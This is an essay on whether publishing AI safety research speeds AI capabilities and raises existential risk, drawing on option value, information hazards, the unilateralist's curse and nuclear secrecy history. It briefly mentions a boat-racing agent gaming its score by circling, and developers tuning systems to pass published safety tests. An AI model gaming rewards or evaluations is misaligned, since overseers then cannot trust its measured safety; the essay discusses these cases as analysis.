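# Publishing AI safety research as an irreversible act: does it speed up AI capabilities and raise existential risk?

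## The argument and the terms it uses

AI safety research is technical work that aims to make AI systems behave as their designers intend, or to find out whether they do. Most of the people who do it publish their results, as scientists in other fields do. Some people have long worried that publishing does harm, because a method for making an AI system follow instructions, or for seeing how it works inside, can also help somebody build a more powerful system sooner. If powerful AI is dangerous, a paper written to reduce the danger might add to it, and publication cannot be undone once people have read the paper. The main reply is that the knowledge also has lasting benefits, since people who face decisions about AI later will probably decide better if they know more.

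In this dispute, *capabilities* means both what an AI system can do and the research that extends those abilities. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, for example through a worldwide dictatorship that never ended.

### The premises

Written out, the argument against publishing goes like this:

1. Release is permanent. Once a result is public, nobody can make it private again.
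2. Safety results help people build stronger AI.
3. Stronger AI sooner means more existential risk.
4. The safety that publishing buys does not outweigh the extra risk.

So publishing safety research raises existential risk, and nobody can undo the publication.

Almost all of the argument is empirical. Researchers can check whether safety results have helped people build stronger AI by looking at what a given technique did for later systems. Whether earlier AI means more risk is also an empirical question, but the evidence is indirect because the relevant facts lie mostly in the future. The claim about the balance depends on both answers and on how much safety is gained, which is hard to measure. Only the claim of permanence is partly a matter of definition. It is close to a truism in the literal sense, but whether people can still undo the effects of a release is an empirical question.

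A little algebra shows how the pieces fit. Call *a* the counterfactual acceleration, meaning how many months sooner a capability arrives than it would have without the publication. Call *r* the existential risk that each month of earlier arrival adds, and *s* the risk that the published result removes. Publishing then raises risk on balance when

*a* × *r* > *s*.

If, to use made-up figures, a paper brings a capability forward by two months and each month adds 0.01 percentage points of risk, the paper has to remove more than 0.02 percentage points of risk to be worth publishing. The argument fails if *a* is zero, perhaps because three other groups were about to release the same idea, no matter how dangerous AI is. It also fails if *r* is zero, no matter how much the paper sped up capabilities. The formula is crude, since a month may matter far more at one time than at another, but it separates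 counterfactual acceleration from the *capabilities externality*, which people often confuse with it. The capabilities externality of a piece of safety research is the advance in general capabilities that it causes as a side effect. That advance can be large while the counterfactual acceleration is tiny, if somebody else would soon have made the same advance.

The safety side of the inequality has several parts. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, lists three abilities that safe development depends on: developing new capabilities safely, tracking and forecasting the risk, and holding capabilities back when safety requires it. Published safety research mostly helps with the first two. If it does harm, it probably does so by weakening the third, because more people then know how to advance capabilities.

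Permanence makes mistakes about *a*, *r* and *s* more serious, though it is not itself a term in the inequality. A researcher can usually release a withheld paper later but cannot undo publication. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known *option value*. Arguments from option value are easy to overstate, and *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that reversibility comes in degrees.

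Some people deny that safety results give capabilities researchers anything new. In *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, Cameron D. (2026) describes how safety-minded people use a version of this argument to excuse their own talk about capabilities. They say that the professionals have already thought harder about these questions, so nothing safety-minded people write can speed them up. Cameron D. used to accept this but now thinks it is wrong, because some questions have so many parts and connections to other questions that there are always more plausible lines of thought to follow, and it is hard to be sure the professionals have followed them all. Cameron D. does not know what to do about this and allows that the answer may be "nothing".

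### How one technique can serve both ends

Two families of technique come up often. One is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. For example, the model writes two summaries of a letter and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, a second model learns to predict which summaries people will prefer, and the developers adjust the first model until the second gives its summaries high scores.

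Safety researchers want AI systems to learn from people's preferences because designers are bad at writing down what they want. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, cite a system trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game. It learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A person comparing two clips of the game would presumably have preferred the boat that finished. But a model that does what people want is also a better product, which is why some people suspect that RLHF research speeds up AI capabilities.

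The other family is *interpretability*, the study of how a neural network computes its outputs internally. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted by training, rather than from rules written by hand. One method is to look for the few features of an input that would change the network's decision most if they changed slightly. An engineer who tries this on a network that labels photographs of ships might find that it responds mainly to the water. The engineer would then know both that the network is untrustworthy and how to build a better one.

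### The worry before 2026

This concern dates back to at least 2011, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase "attention hazard" for the danger that pointing at a risky idea draws people to it. Ben West, a questioner in *AMA* (Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026), remembers somebody saying at a conference in 2015 that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, was doing net harm for this reason.

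Critch and Krueger were more systematic, discussing the possible side effects of each of 29 directions of technical research that might help prevent AI from causing human extinction. They kept the directions that had side effects because otherwise "the result would have been a very empty document".

Critch and Krueger describe one way that work on transparency and explainability, which together cover what others call interpretability, could fail. The tools could let engineers build much more complex systems, then stop working as those systems approach the point where they could threaten humanity. Engineers would have reached dangerous systems faster and without the means to inspect them. The same could happen with methods that make an AI system report accurately how confident it is. A good theory of how reasoners with limited computing power behave would speed up machine learning research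 in general, because researchers could skip experiments whose results they could predict. Critch and Krueger say they cannot tell whether such a theory would raise or lower existential risk.

Their entry on preference learning, the field that includes RLHF, reads oddly today. They give manipulation as the specific side effect, since an AI system or institution that knows exactly what people want can use that knowledge to gain their trust and exploit it. They do not mention faster capabilities progress there, though their general warning about this whole group of research directions does include racing between developers.

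Critch and Krueger present these side effects as things that might happen, give no numbers for them, and call their own method of assessment very far from mature. The list is therefore good evidence that safety researchers took the problem seriously by 2020, but not of how large the problem is. They also write that societies usually learn from releasing a technology too early, but nobody learns from an error that causes human extinction. Extinction is irreversible in a different and much worse way than publishing a paper. The argument against publishing is that this irreversible act may make extinction more likely.

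In 2020 Critch and Krueger could also say that the AI systems then in use were too limited to pose an existential risk. As of December 2026, AI companies use their own models for AI research, and the public often cannot use the strongest models. In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, Brinton uses a chart by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to calculate that the models available inside the AI company Anthropic were on average ahead of those it had released between late February and late September.

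### Doing, sharing and publishing

People tend to say "publishing" for three acts that carry different risks.

If a team tells nobody about its research, only a handful of people know the result, and they may lose interest or forget the details. But if they work at a company that builds AI, the colleagues best able to turn the result into a stronger model may work nearby. The company could use everything its safety staff discovered without publishing any of it.

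The team can also share the result privately, for example with the safety staff of other companies or with a government testing body. A team that does this hopes that people who care about safety will get the knowledge before those who would only use it to build stronger AI. The team knows how many people it has told and can ask them to be discreet, but it can't make sure that they will be.

Once research is published, anyone may read it. In AI safety, publishing often means putting out a blog post or an online preprint rather than a journal article. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes young researchers who self-publish in step with the latest model releases, partly because those who expect human-level AI within a few years feel they have no time for slow writing. As far as permanence is concerned, a forum post is as much a publication as an article in *Nature*,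 though fewer people look at it before it reaches readers.

Critch and Krueger give an example of safety research that does harm only when it is published. Suppose researchers develop a set of automated tests for whether an AI system is safe. If they release every test, developers can tune their systems to pass, deliberately or by accident, and passing is no longer good evidence of safety. Critch and Krueger conclude that when the stakes are very high, somebody should always withhold some tests from the people who design the system. They see no problem with developing the tests or giving them to an independent examiner. This harm doesn't depend on speeding up AI, so a person could reject every claim about acceleration and still want to keep some safety research private.

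The argument against publishing therefore counts against doing the research only if one also assumes that results leak or that the danger comes from the researchers' own employer.

### Why the ability to undo an act might matter

The emphasis on irreversibility also comes from a debate outside AI about whether anyone can tell what does good in the long run. Impartial altruists want to do good for everyone equally, wherever and whenever they live. DiGiovanni (2026) concludes in *Cluelessness* that impartial altruism gives them no justification for preferring any act to any other.

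The argument holds that to prefer one act for its consequences, an altruist should have grounds to expect that an idealised self, able to add up all the consequences of both acts, would rate it higher. An altruist with too coarse a picture of those consequences has no such grounds, and DiGiovanni holds that everyone's picture is that coarse. People can think of a future in which "misaligned AIs take over", but not of the countless different worlds the phrase covers, and some possibilities have occurred to nobody. A gambler who knows nothing about a coin can say fifty-fifty, but DiGiovanni claims that any exact probability is arbitrary here, and that some reasonable probabilities favour one act while others favour its rival. On this view, people can still be guided by honesty and compassion, but not by totals of good and bad across the whole future.

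A commenter in the discussion thread of *Cluelessness Critiques Week* argued that even a cash gift to poor families might slightly raise the population, slightly speed up human progress and so increase the risk from AI. If effects this small count, they also count for AI safety research.

Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, invited essays in reply on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Entrants could accept DiGiovanni's conclusion and say what an altruist should do anyway. A preference for acts that can be undone is a reply of this kind. Some well-meant acts will turn out badly and nobody knows which, so it makes sense to favour those that later people can repair, and to count against the others how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. *Hard-to-reverse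 decisions destroy option value* (2017) had already applied similar advice to the movement's own choices, such as whether to grow large or become openly political. Creating and spreading knowledge does about as badly by this test as any ordinary act can.

However, an act can be repaired only if somebody notices that it has gone wrong, and it is not obvious how they would notice if nobody can judge long-run consequences. A person who fully accepts DiGiovanni's conclusion also cannot use the argument against publishing as it stands, because "stronger AI sooner means more existential risk", taken as a reason to act, requires the long-run judgement that the conclusion rules out. They are left with only the asymmetry between waiting, which leaves both choices open, and publishing, which closes one.

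Most people in this dispute do not go that far. The competition drew 76 essays, and Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, report that none of them changed the judges' minds significantly, though DiGiovanni was one of the three judges. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* takes the milder position that even when a question is very hard, it may still be possible to form a reasonable expectation about it. The argument against publishing requires only this milder position. People who can estimate the effects of their work, but often get them wrong, have good reason to ask how hard a mistake would be to correct.

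## What it means that published knowledge cannot be taken back

Sunstein (2010) grants in *Irreversibility* that every act is irreversible in the sense that nobody can go back and not do it, but he offers two more useful meanings. An act may be called irreversible because it uses up flexibility people might want later, or because it destroys something unique and irreplaceable. Publishing a paper destroys nothing unique, so objections to its permanence must be about lost flexibility.

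### Reversal cost

*Reversal cost* is what it would take to restore the situation before an act. Dyeing a white cloth black, for example, takes far less work than making it white again. In *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, Schubert and Garfinkel define a decision's reversibility as one divided by the direct cost of going back. This cost covers only the switch itself, not what people miss by no longer being in the original situation. It is infinite if going back is impossible.

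A publication becomes harder to reverse over time. Suppose a team posts a method for choosing better training data and regrets it an hour later. They can delete the post and write to the dozen people who opened it. After a month there are copies on other sites, and readers have told their colleagues. After a year companies may have trained models with the method, and reversing the publication would mean scrapping those models and making several thousand people forget the method. A formal retraction doesn't help, because it warns readers that a result is unreliable, and an information hazard is harmful because the information is true. A retraction would probably also attract attention.

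A simple way to allow for reversal cost is to subtract a penalty for it. If EV is the expected value of an act and R is its reversal cost, the act gets the score

EV − λR,

where λ (lambda) sets how heavily reversal cost counts. A person with λ at zero ignores the matter, and a person with a very large λ would hardly ever do anything lasting.

This rule is weak because it gives no way to choose λ. Suppose publishing has an expected value of 1.2 and R, the burden of undoing it, is 12, in arbitrary units. The score is positive if λ is below 0.1 and negative if it is above. Someone who wants to publish can choose 0.05, someone who doesn't can choose 0.2, and neither can show that the other is wrong. If R is infinite, the rule forbids every publication for any λ above zero, even a proof that nobody could misuse.

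The rule also penalizes irreversible acts that nobody will ever want to reverse. Nobody could make the world forget that germs cause disease, but it would be odd to hold that against the people who discovered it. The penalty should depend on how likely people are to want to reverse the act, and whether they would realize this in time.

### What waiting is for

Economists studied this problem in the 1970s, when they asked whether to develop wild land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published one analysis in 1974, and Claude Henry published another that year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model in its simplest form. A planner has a tract of land and two periods in which to develop it or leave it wild. Development is permanent. Nobody knows what the land will be worth in the second period, either developed or wild,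 until that period begins.

A planner who forgets about the coming information works out the average value of the developed land and the average value of the wild land, and picks whichever is larger. A planner who remembers it can leave the land alone for now and choose once the facts are in. Write D for the second-period value of the land if developed and W for its value if wild. The advantage of the planner who remembers is

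E[max(D, W)] − max(E[D], E[W]),

where E stands for the average over everything that might turn out to be true. This is never negative, because picking the better use in each case does at least as well as picking one use for all cases. It is the option value of leaving the land wild, and a planner who builds in the first period gets none of it. Fisher admits that replacing uncertain benefits with their averages may seem irrational, and adds that generations of cost-benefit analysts have done it, himself included.

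This holds even if the planner doesn't dislike risk. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) applies the idea to tropical rainforests. The prospect of better research on what forests are worth is a reason to conserve more of them now, because the findings will be more useful if the forests are still standing. This is true even though the research may find that forests are worth less than people think.

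This account replaces λ with something people can try to estimate. The penalty for an irreversible act is the value of the information a person could have used by waiting. If no such information is coming, the penalty is zero, even if the act is permanent. Fisher says that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns while waiting, and OECD's *Quasi-option value* likewise states that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

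### A worked example

Suppose a team has a safety result that is either benign or harmful. With probability 0.6 it is benign, and publishing it is worth 10. With probability 0.4 it is harmful, perhaps because it would help capabilities researchers a great deal, and publishing it costs 12. Publishing now is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2.

That is above zero, so the team seems to have a reason to publish. But suppose the team could find out within a year which kind of result it has, and that waiting would reduce the benefit from 10 to 8. The team would then publish only a benign result, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, four times as much as publishing now.

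If they learn nothing during the year, they face the same gamble with a smaller benefit. Publishing at the end of the year is then worth 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 12 = 0, the same as never publishing, so all of the 4.8 comes from learning.

A real team would probably learn something in between. Suppose that after a year they have a test that classifies the result correctly with probability *c*, whichever kind it is, and they publish only if the result passes. Waiting is then worth 9.6*c* − 4.8, which is more than the 1.2 from publishing immediately if *c* is above 0.625.

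Another group may also publish the same result during the year, with probability *q*. If that happens, the payoff is 8 or −12, which has an expected value of zero, and the team's waiting has achieved nothing. With full learning, waiting is therefore worth 4.8 × (1 − *q*), which is better than publishing now only if *q* is below 0.75.

| What the team does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Publishes now | 1.2 |
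| Waits a year and learns which kind of result it has | 4.8 |
| Waits a year and gets a test that is right three times in four | 2.4 |
| Waits a year and learns nothing | 0 |
| Waits a year and learns fully, but others publish first with probability *q* | 4.8 × (1 − *q*) |

These numbers are made up, and the answer depends on them. If the chance of harm is 0.1 instead of 0.4, publishing now is worth 7.8, and waiting a year to learn for certain whether the paper is harmful is worth only 7.2. With these payoffs, waiting is better only if the chance of harm is above one in seven, even when the team would learn the answer for certain. A team that thinks its paper is very probably harmless should usually publish it, even though publication can't be undone.

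The economists' model also assumes, as Graham-Tomasi notes, that information arrives whatever the decision-maker does. That assumption fits research badly, because publishing a result may be how people learn its effects. For example, nobody may know whether a method for making models follow instructions also makes them better programmers until many people have tried it. A team could wait a year to publish and learn nothing more about this. It might get part of the information by first showing the result to a few outsiders, which is a version of the pilot suggested in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*.

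We have little evidence on how large option value is in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions, such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world. Similarly, whether a safety paper brings dangerous systems forward by a week or a year probably matters more than any correction for permanence.

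### When withholding is the irreversible act

In *Adding important nuances*, MichaelA argues that delay can be better than acting now only if people will be able to make a better-informed decision later or the act itself will have become more beneficial. Otherwise they will face the same choice, or a worse one, with the same information. MichaelA thinks that people will usually know more later, but that the act gets worse with time more often than it gets better, because benefits shrink and opportunities pass.

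Withholding AI safety research can also be irreversible, because opportunities to use it pass quickly. A company about to train a model can use a warning about its training method this month, but once it has trained and released the model, the warning helps only with the next one. In the worked example, full learning justifies the wait as long as publishing a year later still brings a benefit of more than 2 out of the original 10. If the paper's only purpose was to inform one decision, publishing it after that decision brings no benefit.

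Climate policy poses the same problem. The OECD chapter explains that a government that waits for better science before cutting emissions avoids spending money it could never recover, but the planet warms while it waits, which is also irreversible. The irreversibility of one choice therefore doesn't settle which one to favor. Schubert and Garfinkel also accept that option value may matter little if the best opportunities are fleeting.

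Permanence also has a good side. Eckerström Liedholm, in *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions*, points out that people who want to do lasting good would like their work to be both persistent and reversible, but that whatever persists is hard to reverse. Engineers could still be using a published safety technique in thirty years because nobody can take it back.

If DiGiovanni is right that nobody can compare the long-run consequences of two acts, option value probably won't help an altruist choose between them, though some people hope it will. Keeping options open does good only if later people use them well, and whether they will is one of the long-run questions that DiGiovanni thinks nobody can answer.

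DiGiovanni also asks whether a particular act keeps options open once we allow for consequences that nobody has thought of. A team that withholds a paper can still publish it later, but a government that would have used the paper to write a sensible rule may lose the chance to do so.

Schubert and Garfinkel concede that being able to switch strategies is no use if there is no way to learn more about which one is better. The team in the worked example whose test is no better than a coin toss is in this position, and it gains nothing by waiting. That team would also have no grounds for putting the chance of harm at 0.4. Option value is a good reason to wait if people believe they can learn something relevant in the time available, but not otherwise.

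### Can people forget how to do something?

Sociologists have questioned whether knowledge is permanent, even in the case of the atomic bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that the world could, in an important though qualified sense, uninvent it. Building a bomb takes *tacit knowledge*, which is held in people "rather than words, equations, or diagrams". Riding a bicycle is the usual example, since people who ride well can seldom explain how. If weapons designers stop designing and train no successors, their skill will be lost when they die, and anyone who wanted a bomb later would have to repeat something like the original invention.

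The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarises evidence from countries that tried to copy the American design. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans were about to test. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave the work top priority. Copying the bomb still took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. The British also took longer than the original project, although several of their scientists had worked on it.

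Part of the Soviet delay came from the huge effort of producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war, rather than from a lack of skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. They don't expect textbook physics to vanish, barring a social catastrophe.

That last concession matters most for AI safety research, because a paper is more like the textbook than the designer. Authors publish the knowledge they can write down, often with working code, and readers can try it without needing a material like plutonium. The need for tacit knowledge still slows readers down, because getting a method to work on a very large model takes practical skill that a paper may not convey. A publication may therefore bring a capability forward by less than its contents suggest, which makes *a* smaller in the inequality *a* × *r* > *s*,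 but the need for tacit knowledge does little to make the written part easier to take back.

A whole field can still lose a skill if everyone stops practising it, and some people want to make that happen. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament permanent. Nobody is about to stop building AI, so it would be unwise to rely on AI skills being lost this way.

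### Independent discovery

The better objection to permanence is that somebody else would have found the result anyway. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that several people independently making the same discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries appear to have a single discoverer only because others dropped the work when they saw it in print. If Merton was right, a publication usually only changes when the world learns something. The knowledge is still permanent, but the publishing team's effect lasts only until another team would have published.

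MichaelA describes this as a graph with two lines. One shows how widely people would have known something by default, and the other shows how widely they know it after someone discloses it early. The gap closes as the default line rises, even though nobody forgets anything.

In the worked example, waiting for a year stops being worthwhile once the chance that others publish first reaches 0.75. If the risk of a rival publishing is the same each month until one does, a chance of 0.75 over a year corresponds to an average wait of just under nine months. A team that expects rivals sooner than that has little reason to hold back for a year, while a team that expects none for five years has a strong reason to do so.

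Wartime physics is an unusually clean test of how often independent discovery happens, because the research groups could not read each other's work. In *Secrecy, simultaneous discovery, and the theory of nuclear reactors*, Weart traces the four-factor formula, an elementary tool for working out whether a reactor can sustain a chain reaction. Groups in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States found it independently at least six times, so secrecy did not keep any of them from having it.

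But Weart also found that most of the groups ignored the formula once they had it. Six groups can have the same idea and only one or two of them do anything with it. "Others will think of it" is therefore a weaker reason to publish than it sounds, because what others learn from a publication may be that the idea works and deserves a year of their time.

### Fission, 1939–40

The physicists who discovered that uranium atoms could split, and then realised what this might lead to, faced a choice similar to that of a worried AI safety researcher. Spencer Weart tells the story in *Scientists with a secret*, in Physics Today. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at the centre of the first arguments about secrecy, asked colleagues to keep quiet about chain reactions. A group in Paris under Frédéric Joliot published anyway in the spring of 1939, and the attempt collapsed. Self-censorship among physicists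 became fairly complete only more than a year later.

By then much of the research on fission had been published. In January 1940 the Princeton physicist Louis Turner reviewed it and cited nearly a hundred papers from the year since fission's discovery. In May Turner sent Szilard a short article on getting atomic energy from the common form of uranium and asked whether to hold it back. Turner thought it too speculative to do harm, "but that is for someone else to say". The article pointed towards plutonium and was not published until after the war.

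The graphite measurements are the most famous case. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In 1940 Szilard and Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, found that very pure graphite would do. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed not to publish. In Germany the physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite in early 1941 and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because the sample was impure. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from one plant in occupied Norway, and never built a working reactor.

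If Fermi and Szilard had published, Bothe might have noticed the mistake, but how much this would have changed is uncertain. Some historians think German army officials knew purer graphite would work and rejected it because of its cost, and the German project had other problems. The episode is good evidence that withholding one measurement can deprive a competitor of something useful for several years, and weaker evidence that doing so altered the course of the war.

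The graphite result and the four-factor formula also suggest that knowledge is more worth withholding when others would struggle to reproduce it. Any competent theorist could derive the formula from what physicists already knew, but the measurement took great care and expensive, unusually pure material, and a rival who tried to repeat it got it wrong. In AI, a neat idea for a training method has probably already occurred to several people, while a finding that depends on months of experiments with a very large model may not have.

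Even temporary secrecy could be useful. When Glenn Seaborg's group discovered plutonium, they sent two letters about it to the *Physical Review*, but the details were not published until after the war, according to a review of a history of nuclear secrecy (Inference, 2021). The group still had a dated record of their findings, so they could delay publication without losing credit.

After the war, many of those who had built the bomb turned against secrecy. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, former Manhattan Project scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept". In the autumn of 1945, William Stephens and eight young colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn how the bomb worked and publish the details. This is consistent with the secrecy of 1940, because a delay of two or three years mattered a lot in a war that everyone expected to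 end, and much less in a rivalry with no end in sight. A safety researcher who withholds a result needs some idea of what will have changed by the time it comes out.

### What AI research agents change

Everything so far assumes that it is people who read papers and rediscover ideas, at roughly human speed. AI systems now do some of this work, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how efficiently they do one part of it, choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research that had no solutions online. For each problem, a model described in words the experiment it wanted, a separate coding agent built and ran it, and the model used the report to choose the next experiment. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. The 24 human experts worked with the same coding agent under the same limits, and the best human attempt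 at each problem was the standard.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard. It could match in roughly 17 hours of computing what the best expert had reached in 40, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but all of it is above the human standard. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up.

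The faster trend is the relevant one for independent discovery. A team that withholds a result wants to know how soon someone else will match it, and an outsider with a good research agent may now need much less time to do so. The outsider doesn't have to find the same idea, because any method that reaches the same performance provides the same capability.

This conclusion is limited because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems for the models and picked ones with quick feedback and answers that were easy to check. An outsider who has never heard of a withheld result also has to pick the right problem, and models seem to be worse at that kind of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared how models and experienced researchers judged 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated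 77% for another human researcher. So agents will probably rediscover a better training recipe well before they rediscover an unusual idea about what makes an AI system trustworthy.

Agents also put published ideas to use sooner. A team that regretted a post after a month could once assume that few readers had tried the method. If readers have agents that can test a new paper overnight, the period in which a mistake is easy to correct shrinks from months to days.

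AI agents weaken the case for waiting to publish only if they speed up rediscovery by rivals more than they speed up the team's own learning about its result, and nobody seems to have measured the difference. Faster discovery seems to favour publishing, because others will find the result anyway, and faster use seems to favour caution. But agents can also help a cautious team test its result for dangerous uses before release. If rivals become twice as quick to rediscover the result, and the team can do its year of testing in six months, the chance that somebody else publishes first stays the same.

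In one respect AI has made publication more permanent than it was in Szilard's time. Developers train models on text from the internet, and deleting a page does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Jaffe and Sherburn published their method and results but kept the eight problems private, so that solutions would not reach the models they want to test next.

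## The case for withholding safety research by default

Some people want safety researchers to share results only with trusted colleagues unless they have a specific reason to publish, which would reverse the usual practice. Their argument can hold even if the average safety paper does no harm, as long as researchers are bad at identifying the harmful ones and publishing one by mistake does more harm than holding back a good one. Withholding a result also leaves researchers free to publish it later.

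### Harm from true information

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The paper lists about thirty kinds, including film spoilers, but only a few have much to do with AI safety research.

An *idea hazard* is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, because a well-prepared reader can work them out. Sometimes the reader only needs to learn that something is possible. If a safety team reports that a certain kind of feedback made its model much better at long tasks, other developers know what to try, so the team gains little by leaving out the code.

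An *attention hazard* can come from ideas that are already public. Somebody who wants to do harm has many options to search through, and Bostrom points out that experts narrow the search when they discuss what worries them most. The same may be true of a company looking for ways to build stronger AI. It may overlook a method in an obscure preprint for two years, until a well-known safety researcher explains why the method is frightening.

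A *development hazard* arises when accumulating knowledge lets people do more, including dangerous things, even if no one intends harm. Bostrom's example is the physics that led to the atomic bomb. He writes that physicists who never considered where their work might lead were perhaps excusably naive, but that scientists who know that history would have less excuse. This hazard best fits the worry about AI, because the people who turn a safety result into a more dangerous system may be well-meaning engineers in a hurry.

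Bostrom argues that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing about it, because ignorance is dangerous too and clumsy suppression draws attention. The British government's attempt to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, made it a bestseller. But the risk of drawing attention is partly a point in favour of secrecy as a default. If a group publishes nearly everything and then goes quiet about one topic, outsiders can guess that it has found something. They learn much less from the silence of a group that seldom publishes.

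### Twenty groups and one decision

Even if every team judges its own papers carefully, the field as a whole may release too much. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why. Suppose that 20 groups hold the same harmful result, that all of them want only the common good, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the result safe. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 hold back is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 12%. The chance that at least one group publishes is therefore 88%. In general it is

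1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*,

where *p* is each group's chance of making the mistake and *N* is the number of groups. To bring the overall chance down to 10%, each of the 20 groups would have to cut its error rate from 10% to about 0.5%.

This is the *unilateralist's curse*, and it arises even though nobody in the example is selfish or biased. Some groups guess too high and some too low. Their errors would cancel out in an average, but the most optimistic group decides for everyone. The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

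The publication of the hydrogen bomb's mechanism is a real case of one group overriding the rest. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had decided not to tell. Staff at the magazine the *Progressive* believed that nuclear secrecy was keeping the public out of decisions about the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and printed it. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether this did more harm than good.

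The 88% figure depends heavily on the groups judging independently. If the 20 groups read the same forums and share so many assumptions that they amount to four independent judges, the figure falls to 34%. If they all make the same mistakes, it falls to 10%. AI safety is a small field whose members talk to one another often, so the true figure is probably well below 88%. But secrecy would raise it again, because groups that can't discuss a result have to judge it separately.

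Bostrom and colleagues offer three remedies. One is that the groups can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, though this is awkward when the dispute is about whether to share the information.

A group can also correct its own estimate, without talking to anyone, by asking what publishing is probably worth if every other group thinks the result should stay private. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the size of this correction in a simple model, where the true values of possible acts vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 and each group's estimate has an error of the same typical size. A lone group should act whenever its estimate is above zero. If two groups could act, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54. With four groups, the threshold is about 1.

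The last remedy is to defer to others about what to do, even while still thinking they are wrong. Even letting the tallest person decide would lift the curse, because the chance of a mistake would fall back to one person's 10%. A majority vote would lower it much further. If 20 independent groups each have a 10% error rate, the chance that most of them wrongly vote to publish is less than one in a million. If a real vote is impossible, each group can imagine how one would go and abide by the result.

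Biologists have managed something like this. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments in combining DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the dangers. They kept to this until February 1975, when attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines. In the early 2000s the editors of a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that was easy to misuse. AI safety researchers often publish their work themselves, so an agreement among journals would miss much of it.

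It is also unclear who should vote. If only people able to publish can vote, the result tilts towards publishing, because those who stayed out of a field they thought too dangerous have no say.

The curse is a good reason to set a stricter standard for publishing, but it doesn't show that publication should be the exception. It also gives a group little reason to hold back alone. If the other 19 groups go on as before, there is only about a 14% chance that they all stay silent, so one group's restraint will probably change only who publishes first. When many groups have the same result, secrecy does much good only if it is a shared norm.

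A field that gave every worried colleague a veto would have the opposite problem and withhold too much. If five people must approve a harmless and useful paper, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is 41%.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may count against their view. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the hopeless American position in Vietnam, and would presumably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues argue that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in earlier centuries were so deferential that a push towards acting alone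 did them good. Scientists today win prizes for being first, so they may need a push the other way.

This answer seems right about AI research, where being first earns a lot of credit. History is also a poor guide here because, as Critch and Krueger pointed out, nobody learns from an error that causes human extinction.

### Who gains more from a shared insight

Another argument for secrecy is that far more people and money go into making AI more powerful than into making it safe. Anyone can read a published insight, so most people who use it will use it to build stronger AI. Safety research has to succeed before somebody builds a system that nobody can control, so its speed matters only relative to that of capabilities research. On this view, a researcher should ask whether a paper would help safety more than it would help capabilities, and usually it wouldn't.

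People who argue this way also say that safety methods are fragile, so a developer who copies one carelessly may get a more useful model without making it safer. The strictest of them conclude that researchers should discuss ideas about AI only in private with people they trust, or with no one if they have nobody to trust. They don't accept the excuse that a paper will hardly matter, because even a small harmful effect makes things worse.

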